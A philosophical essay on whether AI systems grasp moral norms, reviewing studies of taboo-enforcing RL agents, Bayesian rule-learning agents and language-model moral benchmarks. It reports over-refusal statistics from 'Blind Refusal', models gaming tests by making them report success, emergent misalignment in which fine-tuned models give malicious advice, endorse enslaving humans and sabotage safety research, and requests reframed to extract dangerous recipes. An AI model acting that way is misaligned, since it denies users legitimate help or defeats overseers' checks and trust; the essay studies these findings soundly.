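| Firing at an unmarked agent | −20 for the shooter, −35 for the target |
| Firing at a marked agent | +15 for the shooter, −35 for the target |

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. They first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that started leaving the taboo berries alone. In a further version, Köster and colleagues added a taboo on a harmless berry. This gave the agents more practice at punishing, which made punishment more reliable, so they learned to avoid the poison sooner. For a stretch in the middle of training, these groups earned more total reward than groups with only the useful taboo, even after subtracting the reward lost to the extra punishment.

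To see what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues switched off learning and placed each agent in a room containing only one object for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the taboos were slow to approach a taboo berry, including the harmless one, and quick to shoot a marked agent. So they had acquired settled dispositions to comply and to enforce, which persisted in a room they had never seen.

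This is more than Mara's village does, since nobody there punishes thieves. But the payoffs explain the agents' behaviour without assuming that they think about a rule. Eating the harmless taboo berry brings 4 points and risks losing 35, so it pays off on average whenever the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%. The taboo again amounts to an expected loss, which here depends on how accurately the neighbours shoot. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes measuring how far someone endorses a norm for its own sake by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. By that measure, agents that learned to comply because others shot them would score very low.

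Their enforcement is no better evidence of a prohibition. Shooting a marked agent earns the shooter 15 points, the value of nearly four berries. Köster and colleagues observe that the skills of enforcement are largely aimed at the violator and not at the violation. If the marking were reversed, so that an agent changed colour for leaving pink berries alone, the shooters would presumably keep shooting whatever was marked. Ben, however, would think that people were punishing the wrong person if they began to punish him for leaving wallets alone.

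The experiment was meant to explain why societies have so many pointless rules, so none of this is a fault in it. In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) count it as an advantage that they need not assume the agents can understand the concept of a rule. They also acknowledge that the environment, not the agents, determined which berries were taboo. The results support the second premise of the main argument because they show that even a disposition to punish can exist without the concept.

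Human enforcement may sometimes be just as simple. *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 120 eight-month-old babies, who could look at an on-screen character to make a stone fall and crush it. The babies chose to punish characters who had behaved antisocially, but they could have done this out of dislike. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that much enforcement, even among adults, may come from a general tendency to feel good about familiar behaviour and bad about unfamiliar behaviour, and to be friendly or unfriendly accordingly.

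Heyes counts complying, enforcing and commenting as normative behaviour. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks whether complying is enough to show that an animal has norms. Female fruit flies that watch others mate come to prefer males of the same colour as those they saw mating. This can create local traditions, but it would be surprising if the flies had norms. Commenting isn't a sure sign of norms either, since "Your behavior is inappropriate" makes a claim about what is permissible, but "I do not like your behavior" doesn't. Köster's agents comply and enforce but can't comment. If the designers gave them a signal to send before they fired, it could mean no more than "fifteen points".

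### Agents that infer which rules are in force

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that come closer to Moor's explicit kind. The agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent can represent two kinds of rules: prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. A rule classifies everything an agent has done as compliance or violation.

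A newcomer starts with a low degree of belief in each of 68 possible rules and watches three experienced agents. It assumes the agents share some set of rules and otherwise pursue their own interests. When one of them passes up an apple it could easily have taken, the newcomer becomes more confident that a rule forbids taking it.

The flowerbed can show how this works. Suppose a newcomer to the village thinks it 10% likely that there is a rule against crossing flowerbeds. It expects people to go around 90% of the time if there is such a rule, and 20% of the time if there isn't. Each villager who goes around multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, and after four villagers they stand at about 46 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a rule as learned at 95%.)

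The newcomer then has to act on what it has inferred. In the formal version of the theory, it subtracts an expected cost from the ordinary reward of any act that might break a rule:

reward − (probability that the rule is in force × cost of breaking it)

If breaking the rule counts as a loss of 20 points, crossing the flowerbed counts as a loss of 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 points. Weighing every possible set of rules like this takes too much computation, so the agents in the experiments used shortcuts. Some obeyed any rule whose probability passed a threshold and ignored the rest. Others picked a set of rules at random, favouring the likelier sets, followed it for a short while and then picked again. With a threshold of 95%, the newcomer would treat the flowerbed rule as certain and count crossing as a loss of the full 20 points. It would go around as long as the detour took fewer than 24 steps. The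 newcomer represents the prohibition explicitly, but still treats it as a loss to weigh against the length of the detour.

In the experiment, newcomers learned most of the five rules that the experienced agents followed within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms only from punishment can need millions. On average, newcomers found 83% of the real rules, but only about a third of the rules they accepted were real. For example, some wrongly concluded that they must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others cleaned it so regularly that nobody had ever seen it in that state.

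Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with new ones to see whether rules would survive. A prohibition on overharvesting passed between generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the population gradually forgot its obligations, which newcomers had fewer chances to observe. In another trial, three agents who began with no shared rules watched one another and tried out possible rules until they agreed on some. Many of these rules benefited no one. None of these experiments involved punishment. The agents complied because their designers had given them an internal penalty for breaking whatever rules they believed in, so they would do well on the test of complying without outside reward.

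These agents can also make some of the inferences that go with "ought". They treat a rule as applying to everyone in the same role, and wanting apples more does not weaken their belief that the rule exists. They can classify their own acts, as well as those of other agents, as violations.

The newcomer is less like Ben in how it responds to a violation. Ben sees a man take a wallet and concludes that the man did wrong, but when the newcomer sees a villager walk across the flowers, it becomes less confident that there is a rule. With the figures above, a single crossing reduces its confidence from 98% to 85%. Something similar happened in the experiment, where farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners in apples but often had to chase them to do so. Newcomers who saw cleaners go unpaid tended to conclude that there was no such duty, and after 300 steps their average confidence in it was only 40%.

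This follows because, for these agents, believing in a norm means believing that nearly everyone follows a certain pattern. People reason this way about some rules. Someone who sees a whole street ignoring a "keep off the grass" sign may decide that the rule has lapsed. But Ben wouldn't decide that theft had become acceptable just because wallets kept disappearing. The agent's belief is a prediction about what others do, and its motive for complying is an aversion to departing from the pattern. Neither the belief nor the motive includes the idea that the act ought not to be done.

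If such an agent moved to Joyce's village, it would see that nobody took the carpenter's saw, even when taking it would have been useful. Unless it knew how fond the villagers were of one another, it would infer a rule against stealing that the villagers had never thought of.

People make much the same mistake. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes an experiment in which participants passed information along a chain, starting with a statement that the Glerks, an imaginary people, do not like eating purple berries because they find them icky. Later participants were less likely to describe what Glerks like and more likely to say what one should do. In their ratings, they were also more inclined to say that eating the berries was forbidden and that someone who ate them would be in trouble. They had turned an inhibition into a prohibition, but they already had the idea of a prohibition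 and used it to think about what should happen to a Glerk who broke the rule. The newcomer, in contrast, would only have begun to doubt that there was a rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding punishment, which could serve as evidence that a rule exists. A newcomer that saw a villager cross the flowers and then heard the neighbours shout at him could become more confident in the rule, not less. It would then be tracking what the villagers hold one another to, which is closer to representing a standard as a standard. But an anthropologist who had learned the village's taboos could also ask whether the neighbours were right to shout, while the newcomer has nothing more to find out once it knows what the villagers punish.

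## Whether language models grasp norms or imitate moral talk

Unlike the newcomer, a language model can discuss whether the neighbours were right to shout. It will probably answer that their complaint about the flowers was fair, and that it matters whether the man was hurrying to help someone. It can also follow the inferences that go with Ben's "ought". If a user describes a man who took a wallet and is glad he did, the model can explain why he still ought to have left it.

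The main argument's first premise, that some AI systems behave well while lacking the concept of "ought", fits agents trained only on reward much better than it fits language models. If a concept is an ability, a system that uses "ought" appropriately, in new combinations and as part of longer thoughts, seems to have a good part of that ability. A sceptic can still say that the model's words don't express any grasp of norms, or that the model grasps norms but this has no influence on what it does. In the second case, the model would resemble Carla, who knows what is wrong and is never moved by it.

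### Performance and competence

If Otto's rulebook contained most of what people have written about right and wrong, his answers would seldom show that he was copying them. He could look up violins and lost hearing aids as well as wallets, and copy out a paragraph of reasons for each. The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling such a system from one that reasons morally. Julia Haas and colleagues discuss it in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026).

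Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a co-author, explained the difference to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. A system performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces those outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Suppose two models advise a hospital on who should get a liver, and both name the same patient. One names her because she is the most ill and likely to survive the operation, the other because her name came first on the list. Both have performed equally well so far, but only the first is likely to choose well in later cases. Haas and colleagues therefore think that competence would be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale.

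Competence in this sense is close to what Arpaly attributes to Huck, who acts for the reasons that make his act right. It doesn't require the concept of "ought". Mara could be morally competent when she lends her saw, so a model that passed every test of competence might still lack the concept, as she does.

The tests that Haas and colleagues propose, as UAB Reporter describes them, are meant to be hard for a system that has memorised the usual answers:

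- Researchers should write new cases that tempt a model towards a familiar but mistaken answer.
- They should put the same case in different words and formats, and see whether the verdict holds.
- They should vary the details of a case, some relevant and some not. Lying to a husband is usually wrong, but less so if the lie protects his surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the day is Monday or Tuesday.

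One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a half-brother. In a case like this, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a baby, and the son would then bring up his own half-brother. A system that relied on familiar words might condemn this as incest, although nobody has slept with a relative. A system that responded to the reasons would be more likely to ask what the parents will tell the child.

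Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms vary between cultures, a problem no clever test can solve, and they suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for different cultures.

Language models can change their moral answers when only the format or wording of a question changes. In one case that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a short free response instead of offering multiple choices. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, reports that strong models gave the same answer only 60–80% of the time when researchers reworded a dilemma. But both options in those dilemmas were defensible. Someone torn between telling the truth and being loyal to a friend may also answer differently on different days, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't know what loyalty is. It would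 be stronger evidence of imitation if rewording changed a model's answer in an easy case.

Other researchers have tested whether a model's general principles affect its particular verdicts. According to MINT Lab, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires, one about which values matter in general and one about particular acts. In people, answers to the first accounted for 17% to 38% of the variation in answers to the second, compared with 1% to 10% in the models. If a model's principles have almost no effect on its verdicts, they are hardly serving as standards. But the low percentages may instead reflect how uniform the models' answers are. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a separate finding that models' answers to such questionnaires vary little, and if a model gives nearly the same answers every time, there is little variation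 for its principles to explain. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are also several generations old.

May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He objects that people who credit models with "moral expertise" are making a claim nobody has the tests to support. This is a good reason to withhold credit, but if adequate tests don't exist, the claim that models lack moral competence is no better supported.

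### Cases in which nobody points out what matters

Most tests of moral reasoning leave less for the test-taker to work out than a real situation would. A typical case might read: "Ben finds a wallet containing a stranger's rent. Should he steal it?" An appendix to the 2025 version of *Discerning What Matters* lists how such cases are edited. The writer keeps only the details that matter, uses words such as "steal" that already suggest a verdict, and ends with a question that makes it obvious there is a dilemma. If Ben found the wallet at a real station, he would have to notice for himself, among many irrelevant details, that a man on the opposite platform was patting his pockets.

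*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify what matters morally in a case. The study used six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each of 12 short cases from published collections, the models had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. They were not asked which verdict was correct.

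For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 cases from an unpublished collection so the models could not have seen them in training. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also collected answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new assessors.

The statistical method gives each model a score β relative to the public's answers. The model wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), so a score of 0 means it wins half the time and a score of 0.33 means it wins about 58% of the time. The table lists these probabilities for picking out relevant features.

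| Model | Chance of beating the public's answer, published cases | Chance of beating the public's answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

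On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five dimensions, and GPT-4o did better on four. On the new cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighting them. The models and the public did about equally well at saying why features mattered and at reaching conclusions.

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, which is fair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though even its answers won about two in five comparisons. The researchers conclude that standard tests overestimate models because they don't test whether models can discern what matters. That may well be right, but the new cases were unfamiliar as well as cluttered, so the models may have done worse because they had no remembered answers to draw on, not because the details distracted them. Researchers could separate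 these explanations by writing each new case twice, with and without the irrelevant details.

Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several responses from the public to each case, but took the first response from each model. This put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments, so it can't explain why they did worse in the second. The philosophers did no better than the public on any dimension. Either training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases, or assessors without that training don't recognise the improvement. If assessors can miss what philosophers do well, they may also miss some of what models do well or badly.

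All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Few comparable studies exist. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper among their 69 that left models to find the moral details in a raw stream of information.

Even if the reversal held for newer models, it would not show that they lack the concept of "ought". An unobservant person can have the concept and still not notice the man patting his pockets. Mara would probably notice him at once, although she couldn't think that anyone ought to return his wallet. The models did worst at noticing, which is what Mara does best, and did better at the reasoning that follows.

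### Asking models to write the marking scheme

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) aims to test models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, including one about a friend who has cooked an unappealing meal to show affection (Joyce's lunch with the affection made explicit). For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria that a good analysis should meet or avoid, and gave each one a weight from −3 to +3. In total, 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria. An AI judge then checks which criteria a model's analysis meets. An analysis gets full marks if it meets all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones.

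MINT Lab reports that models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% on those about logical reasoning. It concludes that models have learned to give inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

However, the marking was severe. To check their criteria, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each. Two groups, arguing for opposite conclusions, averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A good short essay can't mention everything on a list of 20 points, and perhaps it shouldn't try to.

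Zhu and Lazar (2026) make this a large part of their reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*.) They gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of the content of the philosophers' criteria, whereas its own analyses of the same dilemmas scored 70.9%. GPT-5.4's criteria covered 88% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6%. So the models could list many considerations that they left out of their analyses.

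Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side made across 11 models and 100 dilemmas. They found 5,748 that were only in the models' lists and 2,542 that were only in the philosophers', a ratio of 2.26 to 1. But 2,559 of the models' extra points and 542 of the philosophers' concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Without this category, which is more about how to write an analysis than about what matters in the case, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The two sides had almost equal numbers of extra points about consequences, harm and benefit. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the extra points may not be moral considerations.

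Zhu and Lazar's last argument is that the philosophers broke their own rules. The instructions for MoReBench required each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this requirement and propose new wording for those that failed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, often by removing an extra demand. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

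This is good evidence that the low scores had a lot to do with how the philosophers wrote the criteria, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. The criteria written by Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Zhu and Lazar infer that small models already have most of the relevant moral knowledge. But a test on which nearly every model scores about 90% may have become too easy to distinguish good reasoning from a general checklist, with items like "considers how each person would be affected" that make sense for almost any dilemma.

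Otto's enlarged rulebook would surely contain a few such checklists. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons, or how well models would do in messier settings. They cite a study in which morally irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Their reply therefore removes one argument that models lack moral knowledge, but does little to solve the facsimile problem.

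### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

Snoswell and colleagues think that models are much better at knowing what matters than at acting on it. People's requests to chatbots often involve a rule, so one way to investigate this is to test whether the model's response depends on what the rule is like.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) reported such a test in *Blind Refusal*. They used an AI model to generate 1,290 requests for help evading rules. Some rules were fair, legitimate and properly applied. In the other cases, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user was a journalist working under an authoritarian censor. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

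Eighteen model versions from seven families declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with a defective or overridden rule. Some responses were flat refusals, and others offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer without giving the user what he had asked for. The models helped in the remaining 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the cases with a sound rule, so they showed some sensitivity to the difference. Grok 4 helped most, in 58% of the cases with a defective or overridden rule, but it also helped people evade sound rules a third of the time. The GPT-5.4 models helped in between 7.7% and 10.8% of the cases with a defective or overridden rule.

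Pattison and colleagues call the pattern "blind refusal", because the models decline without regard to whether the rule is defensible. The models declined 59.6% of the time even when Pattison and colleagues excluded the many requests that needed information that could be dangerous in other hands, so the risk of misuse doesn't explain all the refusals.

However, not all of the refusals were "blind." In 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. In about a third of all responses, the model refused without discussing this. The true share may be higher, because two people who checked a sample of the ratings found that the AI judge too readily credited models with discussing the rule.

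In those silent refusals, the model resembles an agent averse to anything that looks like rule-breaking. It may well have the concept of an unjust rule, but the response shows no sign of it. The refusals that come with a discussion are more puzzling. Pattison and colleagues think that the models often recognise that the rule is questionable, but that something in their training overrides this. If so, the refusal is like an inhibition that persists whatever the model concludes about the rule, much as people were reluctant to hammer on a pipe even though they knew what it was.

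But someone can think a rule is unjust and still think he shouldn't help a stranger break it. A librarian might sympathise with a tenant whose landlord forbids children, yet not explain how to hide a child from the landlord, because she can't check the story or because the tenant could lose his home. A model can't check anyone's story either. The judge found that about 70% of the responses that didn't help mentioned some independent harm, though Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high. One could test whether such worries are the real reasons for refusing by removing them one at a time. If the story is easy to verify and nobody could come to harm, a model that refused for the librarian's reasons should start to help.

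In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training gives models "shallow behavioral dispositions" without a real capacity for normative deliberation. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. Some models will provide a dangerous recipe if the user presents the request as a matter of honesty or of helping someone in distress. Millière thinks a person who could deliberate would notice that the norms conflicted and work out which should prevail.

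His argument explains why both failures can occur in the same system. A model may refuse the journalist because her request resembles others that its training discouraged, and help a poisoner whose request doesn't. But giving way under pressure doesn't prove that someone can't deliberate. On Gibbard's reading, Milgram's volunteers could deliberate, but that capacity failed to control what they did. A model that fails could lack the capacity or have it and not be controlled by it, and its conduct alone may not show which.

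### Harm and refusal inside the model

When a language model processes a request, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which is its internal state at that point. Researchers can compare these states across many requests and alter them to see how the reply changes.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal states of small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. At the end of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Slightly later, at the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The two groupings did not always match. Zhao and colleagues also pushed the internal states in the direction associated with harm and, separately, in the direction associated with refusal. Pushing toward harm could itself lead to refusal,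 but in a task designed to tell the two directions apart, the pushes had opposite effects on the reply.

This looks much like the difference between Ben and Ana. The model has something that registers harm, which can contribute to a refusal but is distinct from it. If the model had only an inhibition, we would expect to find only the tendency to refuse. The agent at the flowerbed had nothing that registered harm, since it treated nettles and flowers alike. The finding also helps explain how a model could discuss a request sensibly and then refuse it for some other reason.

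Registering harm differs from judging that something is wrong. Mara registers harm all the time. A dentist's drill hurts but is permissible, and Ben's burning of his dead friend's poems is wrong even though it hurts nobody. If the state that Zhao and colleagues found responded to the burning of the poems but not to the drill, it would more plausibly represent wrongness. The state might instead track topics that training has marked as dangerous, such as weapons and drugs. It could then separate harmful from harmless content very well without the model understanding either.

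Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports earlier work in which researchers could identify these kinds from a model's internal states with a simple linear formula, especially in its middle layers. The model had learned the categories from text without anyone teaching it the theory.

These models therefore contain more than a list of approved sentences. But if a system represents the meaning of text in enough detail, a researcher can probably read many things off it, including whether a story mentions water, so finding a moral category this way doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to alter the model's representation of the category and see its behaviour change, as Zhao and colleagues did for harm. The same overview mentions evidence that models adapt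 their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, which a model could do even if it represented fairness very well.

### What a model learns from being trained to misbehave

Some of the most suggestive evidence comes from training models to do something bad. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model gave malicious advice and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans.

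If training had only attached a value to one kind of act, as when an agent learns to avoid a particular flowerbed, the model should have written bad code and otherwise stayed the same. In another version, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant in these examples still wrote insecure code, but the wider misconduct did not appear. The misconduct apparently depended on whether the assistant betrayed the user or did what he had asked. In terms of Sparks's chess example, this model seems to have represented the hustle as well as the move.

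Insecure code, malicious advice and enslaving humanity have little in common except that people would call them all wrong. The model may have the concept of wrongness, and training may have reversed its attitude to whatever falls under it. Or training may have taught it to write like the villains in the many stories it has read, which it could do by knowing what villains typically say. In that case it would be using "wrong" in something like Hare's inverted-commas sense, for the things that people condemn. Even this requires a category that covers very different acts, which the agents trained only on reward lacked.

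*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, bears more directly on prohibition. Researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for instance by making the testing program report success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging research on AI safety. The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

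The agent at the flowerbed could not have learned different lessons from permitted and unpermitted cheating, because both earned the same reward. For the language model, however, permission mattered. Preschoolers likewise judge wearing pyjamas to school by whether it is permitted. The result therefore suggests that words for permission can influence what a model becomes disposed to do, as well as what it says about right and wrong.

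The villain explanation is still possible. In stories and ordinary life, people who break rules tend to do other bad things, while people who do something they were told is fine usually don't. A model that had picked up this pattern could learn from cheating without permission that it is a character who cheats, and from cheating with permission that it is one who follows odd instructions, without learning that cheating ought not to be done. Varying the instructions would partly test this explanation. If describing the exploit as popular or enjoyable worked as well as describing it as permitted, the model would probably be responding to a friendly tone. If only permission worked, it would be harder to deny that the model distinguishes what is allowed from what people like.

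In both studies the model did the bad thing, so neither shows a model holding back because an act was forbidden. Ben wants the money but leaves the wallet anyway, so his judgement shows in his conduct. A comparable model would have learned the exploit and still tend to use it, but would leave it alone after reading that it was forbidden, even when it detected no monitoring. An obedient system might also do this. The model would be closer to Ben if it could also assess whether the person who forbade the exploit had any right to, and if its conclusion affected what it did next.

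## What moral judgement adds to good dispositions

If Ben had no use for money, he would leave wallets alone, as Ana does, whether or not he believed he ought to. His belief matters because he is sometimes short of rent, and Joyce thinks occasions like this help to explain why people make moral judgements at all.

### Why people might need moral judgement

According to Behme's review of *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks moral judgements helped our ancestors survive and reproduce by strengthening their motives, especially when prudence was likely to fail. Sterelny (2012), in *Morality's Dark Past*, sums this up as a partial antidote to weakness of will. Early humans nearly always did best by cooperating, but they kept much of an ape's impulsiveness. A hunter might know that he will need his friend next week and still be tempted to steal the friend's unattended knife. The thought that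 stealing from a friend would be shameful gives him a strong feeling against taking it.

In Joyce's account, the hunter's moral judgements also help others to assess him as a partner, and his moral emotions signal that he is committed to them. Campbell (2012), in *Breakdown of Morality*, similarly treats moral judgements as commitments, which make a person's motives more stable by making them less flexible. Ben no longer considers each wallet on its merits, so he and other people can plan around what he will do.

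Natural selection could have produced cooperation through feeling alone, as it largely seems to have done with parents' protection of their babies. But Joyce doesn't think that people evolved to cooperate whatever the circumstances. Because social life keeps changing, he sees an advantage in being able to moralise any part of it. A fixed fondness for sharing meat is of little use to a group that has moved to the coast and now argues about fishing places. People who have the idea of a prohibition can apply it to fishing as soon as they need to.

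### When sympathy fails

Joyce's villagers manage without moral judgement because he gives them enough sympathy to keep the peace. Real sympathy is less consistent. Suppose an old man who has been rude to everyone for thirty years breaks his hip in January, and the villagers feel only relief that he is staying indoors. Ben would dislike him too, but would take him firewood because he thinks somebody should. Carla might agree that somebody should, but she wouldn't go, because her moral judgements don't motivate her. Mara would have to feel something for him first. She could try to imagine lying cold in bed, and this might work, but she would make the effort only if she already wanted to care about him.

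Sympathy can also favour the wrong person. When the villagers share out the last of the flour, a storyteller everybody loves gets more than a shy widow with four children. If they hadn't noticed that the children were hungry, pointing it out might change their minds. But if they know this and still prefer the storyteller, none of them can think that the widow got less than she was due, because they have no concept of "ought".

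One attachment may also outweigh another. Mara looks after the money for next spring's seed, and her son is in debt. Suppose her wish to pay his debts has a strength of 10, and her concern for the neighbours who need the seed has a strength of 6. Making her more sympathetic generally won't protect the money, because doubling both strengths gives 20 and 12. A separate aversion to touching the money would protect it if its strength were more than 4. But then a neighbour's child falls ill, and Mara's wish to use the money for a doctor has a strength of 8. Without the aversion she would have sent for one, since 8 is more than 6. With it she doesn't, because the aversion and her concern about the seed add up to more than 10.

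Evolution, or a developer, could fix this by weakening the aversion when the money is for a doctor. Further adjustments could deal with floods and funerals, until Mara behaved as Ben would in every case on the list. So a good enough set of dispositions can match the conduct that judgement would produce, but only where something has already sorted the cases. When a new case comes up, Ben can do some of the sorting himself, though he may do it badly or persuade himself that he is only borrowing the seed money.

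Sterelny thinks philosophers give moral judgement too much credit. He is arguing against Philip Kitcher, who holds that norms made human social life possible by restraining people where their altruism failed. Sterelny replies that our ancestors needed self-control and fellow feeling more than rules. He borrows a thought experiment from the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, who imagines an economy cabin full of chimpanzees. He attributes the chaos that would follow to stress and poor impulse control, which wreck a chimpanzee's own plans as well as everyone else's. Humans may have acquired better control partly by making stone tools, which takes long concentration and brings no immediate reward. They also came to enjoy doing things together. Sterelny thinks explicit norms have served mostly as tools of exploitation and oppression since farming began.

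Self-control would not stop Mara from taking the seed money, because she isn't acting on impulse. She calmly puts her son first, and self-control would only help her carry out the theft. The historical charge is more serious. Huck's conscience came from norms that served slave-owners, and nobody in Mara's village could have felt guilty about helping a man to escape. But many people who campaigned against slavery were also making a moral judgement, that slavery was wrong, and Kitcher counts its abolition in America among his examples of moral progress. Sterelny calls his own history a gross oversimplification, but it is still a good reason not to assume that adding moral judgement to a kind agent will make it behave better.

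### A roof in May for a harvest in August

Good dispositions can support a good deal of exchange without anyone owing anything. For example, a neighbour offers to spend three days working on Mara's roof in May if she will help with his harvest in August, which would save him five days. If he cares only about his own time, the bargain is worth making when the chance that she will come is above 3/5, or 60%. Mara can tell him that she expects to want to come. If everyone knows her affections are steady, he might put the chance at 90% and go ahead with the work.

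But they may quarrel in July, and both know this in May. Ben could say he would come even if they had fallen out, because he would owe it. Mara could resolve to come whatever happens, but she can drop a resolution whenever she likes, and her neighbour has no ground for complaint if she does. She could also leave her saw with him as security. That would work as long as she wanted the saw back more than she wanted to avoid him, and many human bargains depend only on incentives like this.

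However, a con man can also say "I owe you" convincingly. Sterelny mentions the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's suggestion that moralising is a way of advertising one's trustworthiness, and advertisements can mislead. Joyce's signal is useful only if people who give it tend to keep their word. The same goes for a language model's promise to keep a secret, since the model can make the promise whether or not it affects what the model does when the next user asks.

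### King Midas and the wrong wishes

Sparks argues that a machine able to help with almost anything needs moral judgement too. He starts from what Stuart Russell calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and regretted it when his food, drink and daughter did. Russell takes this to show that a machine can do limitless damage by achieving a fixed objective. A machine told to cure cancer, for example, might give everyone tumours so that it can run more experiments.

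One of Russell's preference-learning machines would not have turned Midas's daughter to gold, since Midas didn't want that. Sparks thinks learning people's preferences solves only part of the problem, because people can want terrible things and not regret them. Whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or sex, and he thinks people today collectively prefer to treat animals horrifically.

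Russell answers that cruel preferences frustrate the preferences of their victims, so the machine will discount them. But a discount may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1 point of satisfaction from watching a man's humiliation, and the man would lose 400. The total is still 600 in favour, and the humiliation goes ahead. Sparks holds that evil preferences should count for nothing, even if everybody shares them. His argument can be put in steps:

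1. A general-purpose machine that pursues a fixed goal may bring about a disaster.
2. A machine that pursues whatever people prefer may do so too, because people can prefer terrible things.
3. So the machine must be able to ask, of any goal or preference, whether satisfying it would be good.
4. To ask this, it needs an idea of "good" that means more than "satisfies a preference".

In chess, a good move is simply one that makes winning more likely, provided the player is trying to win. Sparks thinks that no such substitute for "good" will work for a machine that operates in every area of life.

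The third step is doubtful. Designers could instead tell the machine to ignore any pleasure people take in the suffering of others, but they would then have to decide what to do about boxing fans, and about a shopkeeper who enjoys seeing her rival close down. Or they could build a machine with sympathy like Mara's. It would refuse to humiliate the man, and it wouldn't need to judge whether humiliating him was good. This would prevent a lot of cruelty, but it would do less for a servant who has never wanted to be anything else, because he isn't suffering and has no frustrated wish for anyone to notice. To see that something may be wrong with his situation, the machine would need to consider what he is entitled to as well as how he feels.

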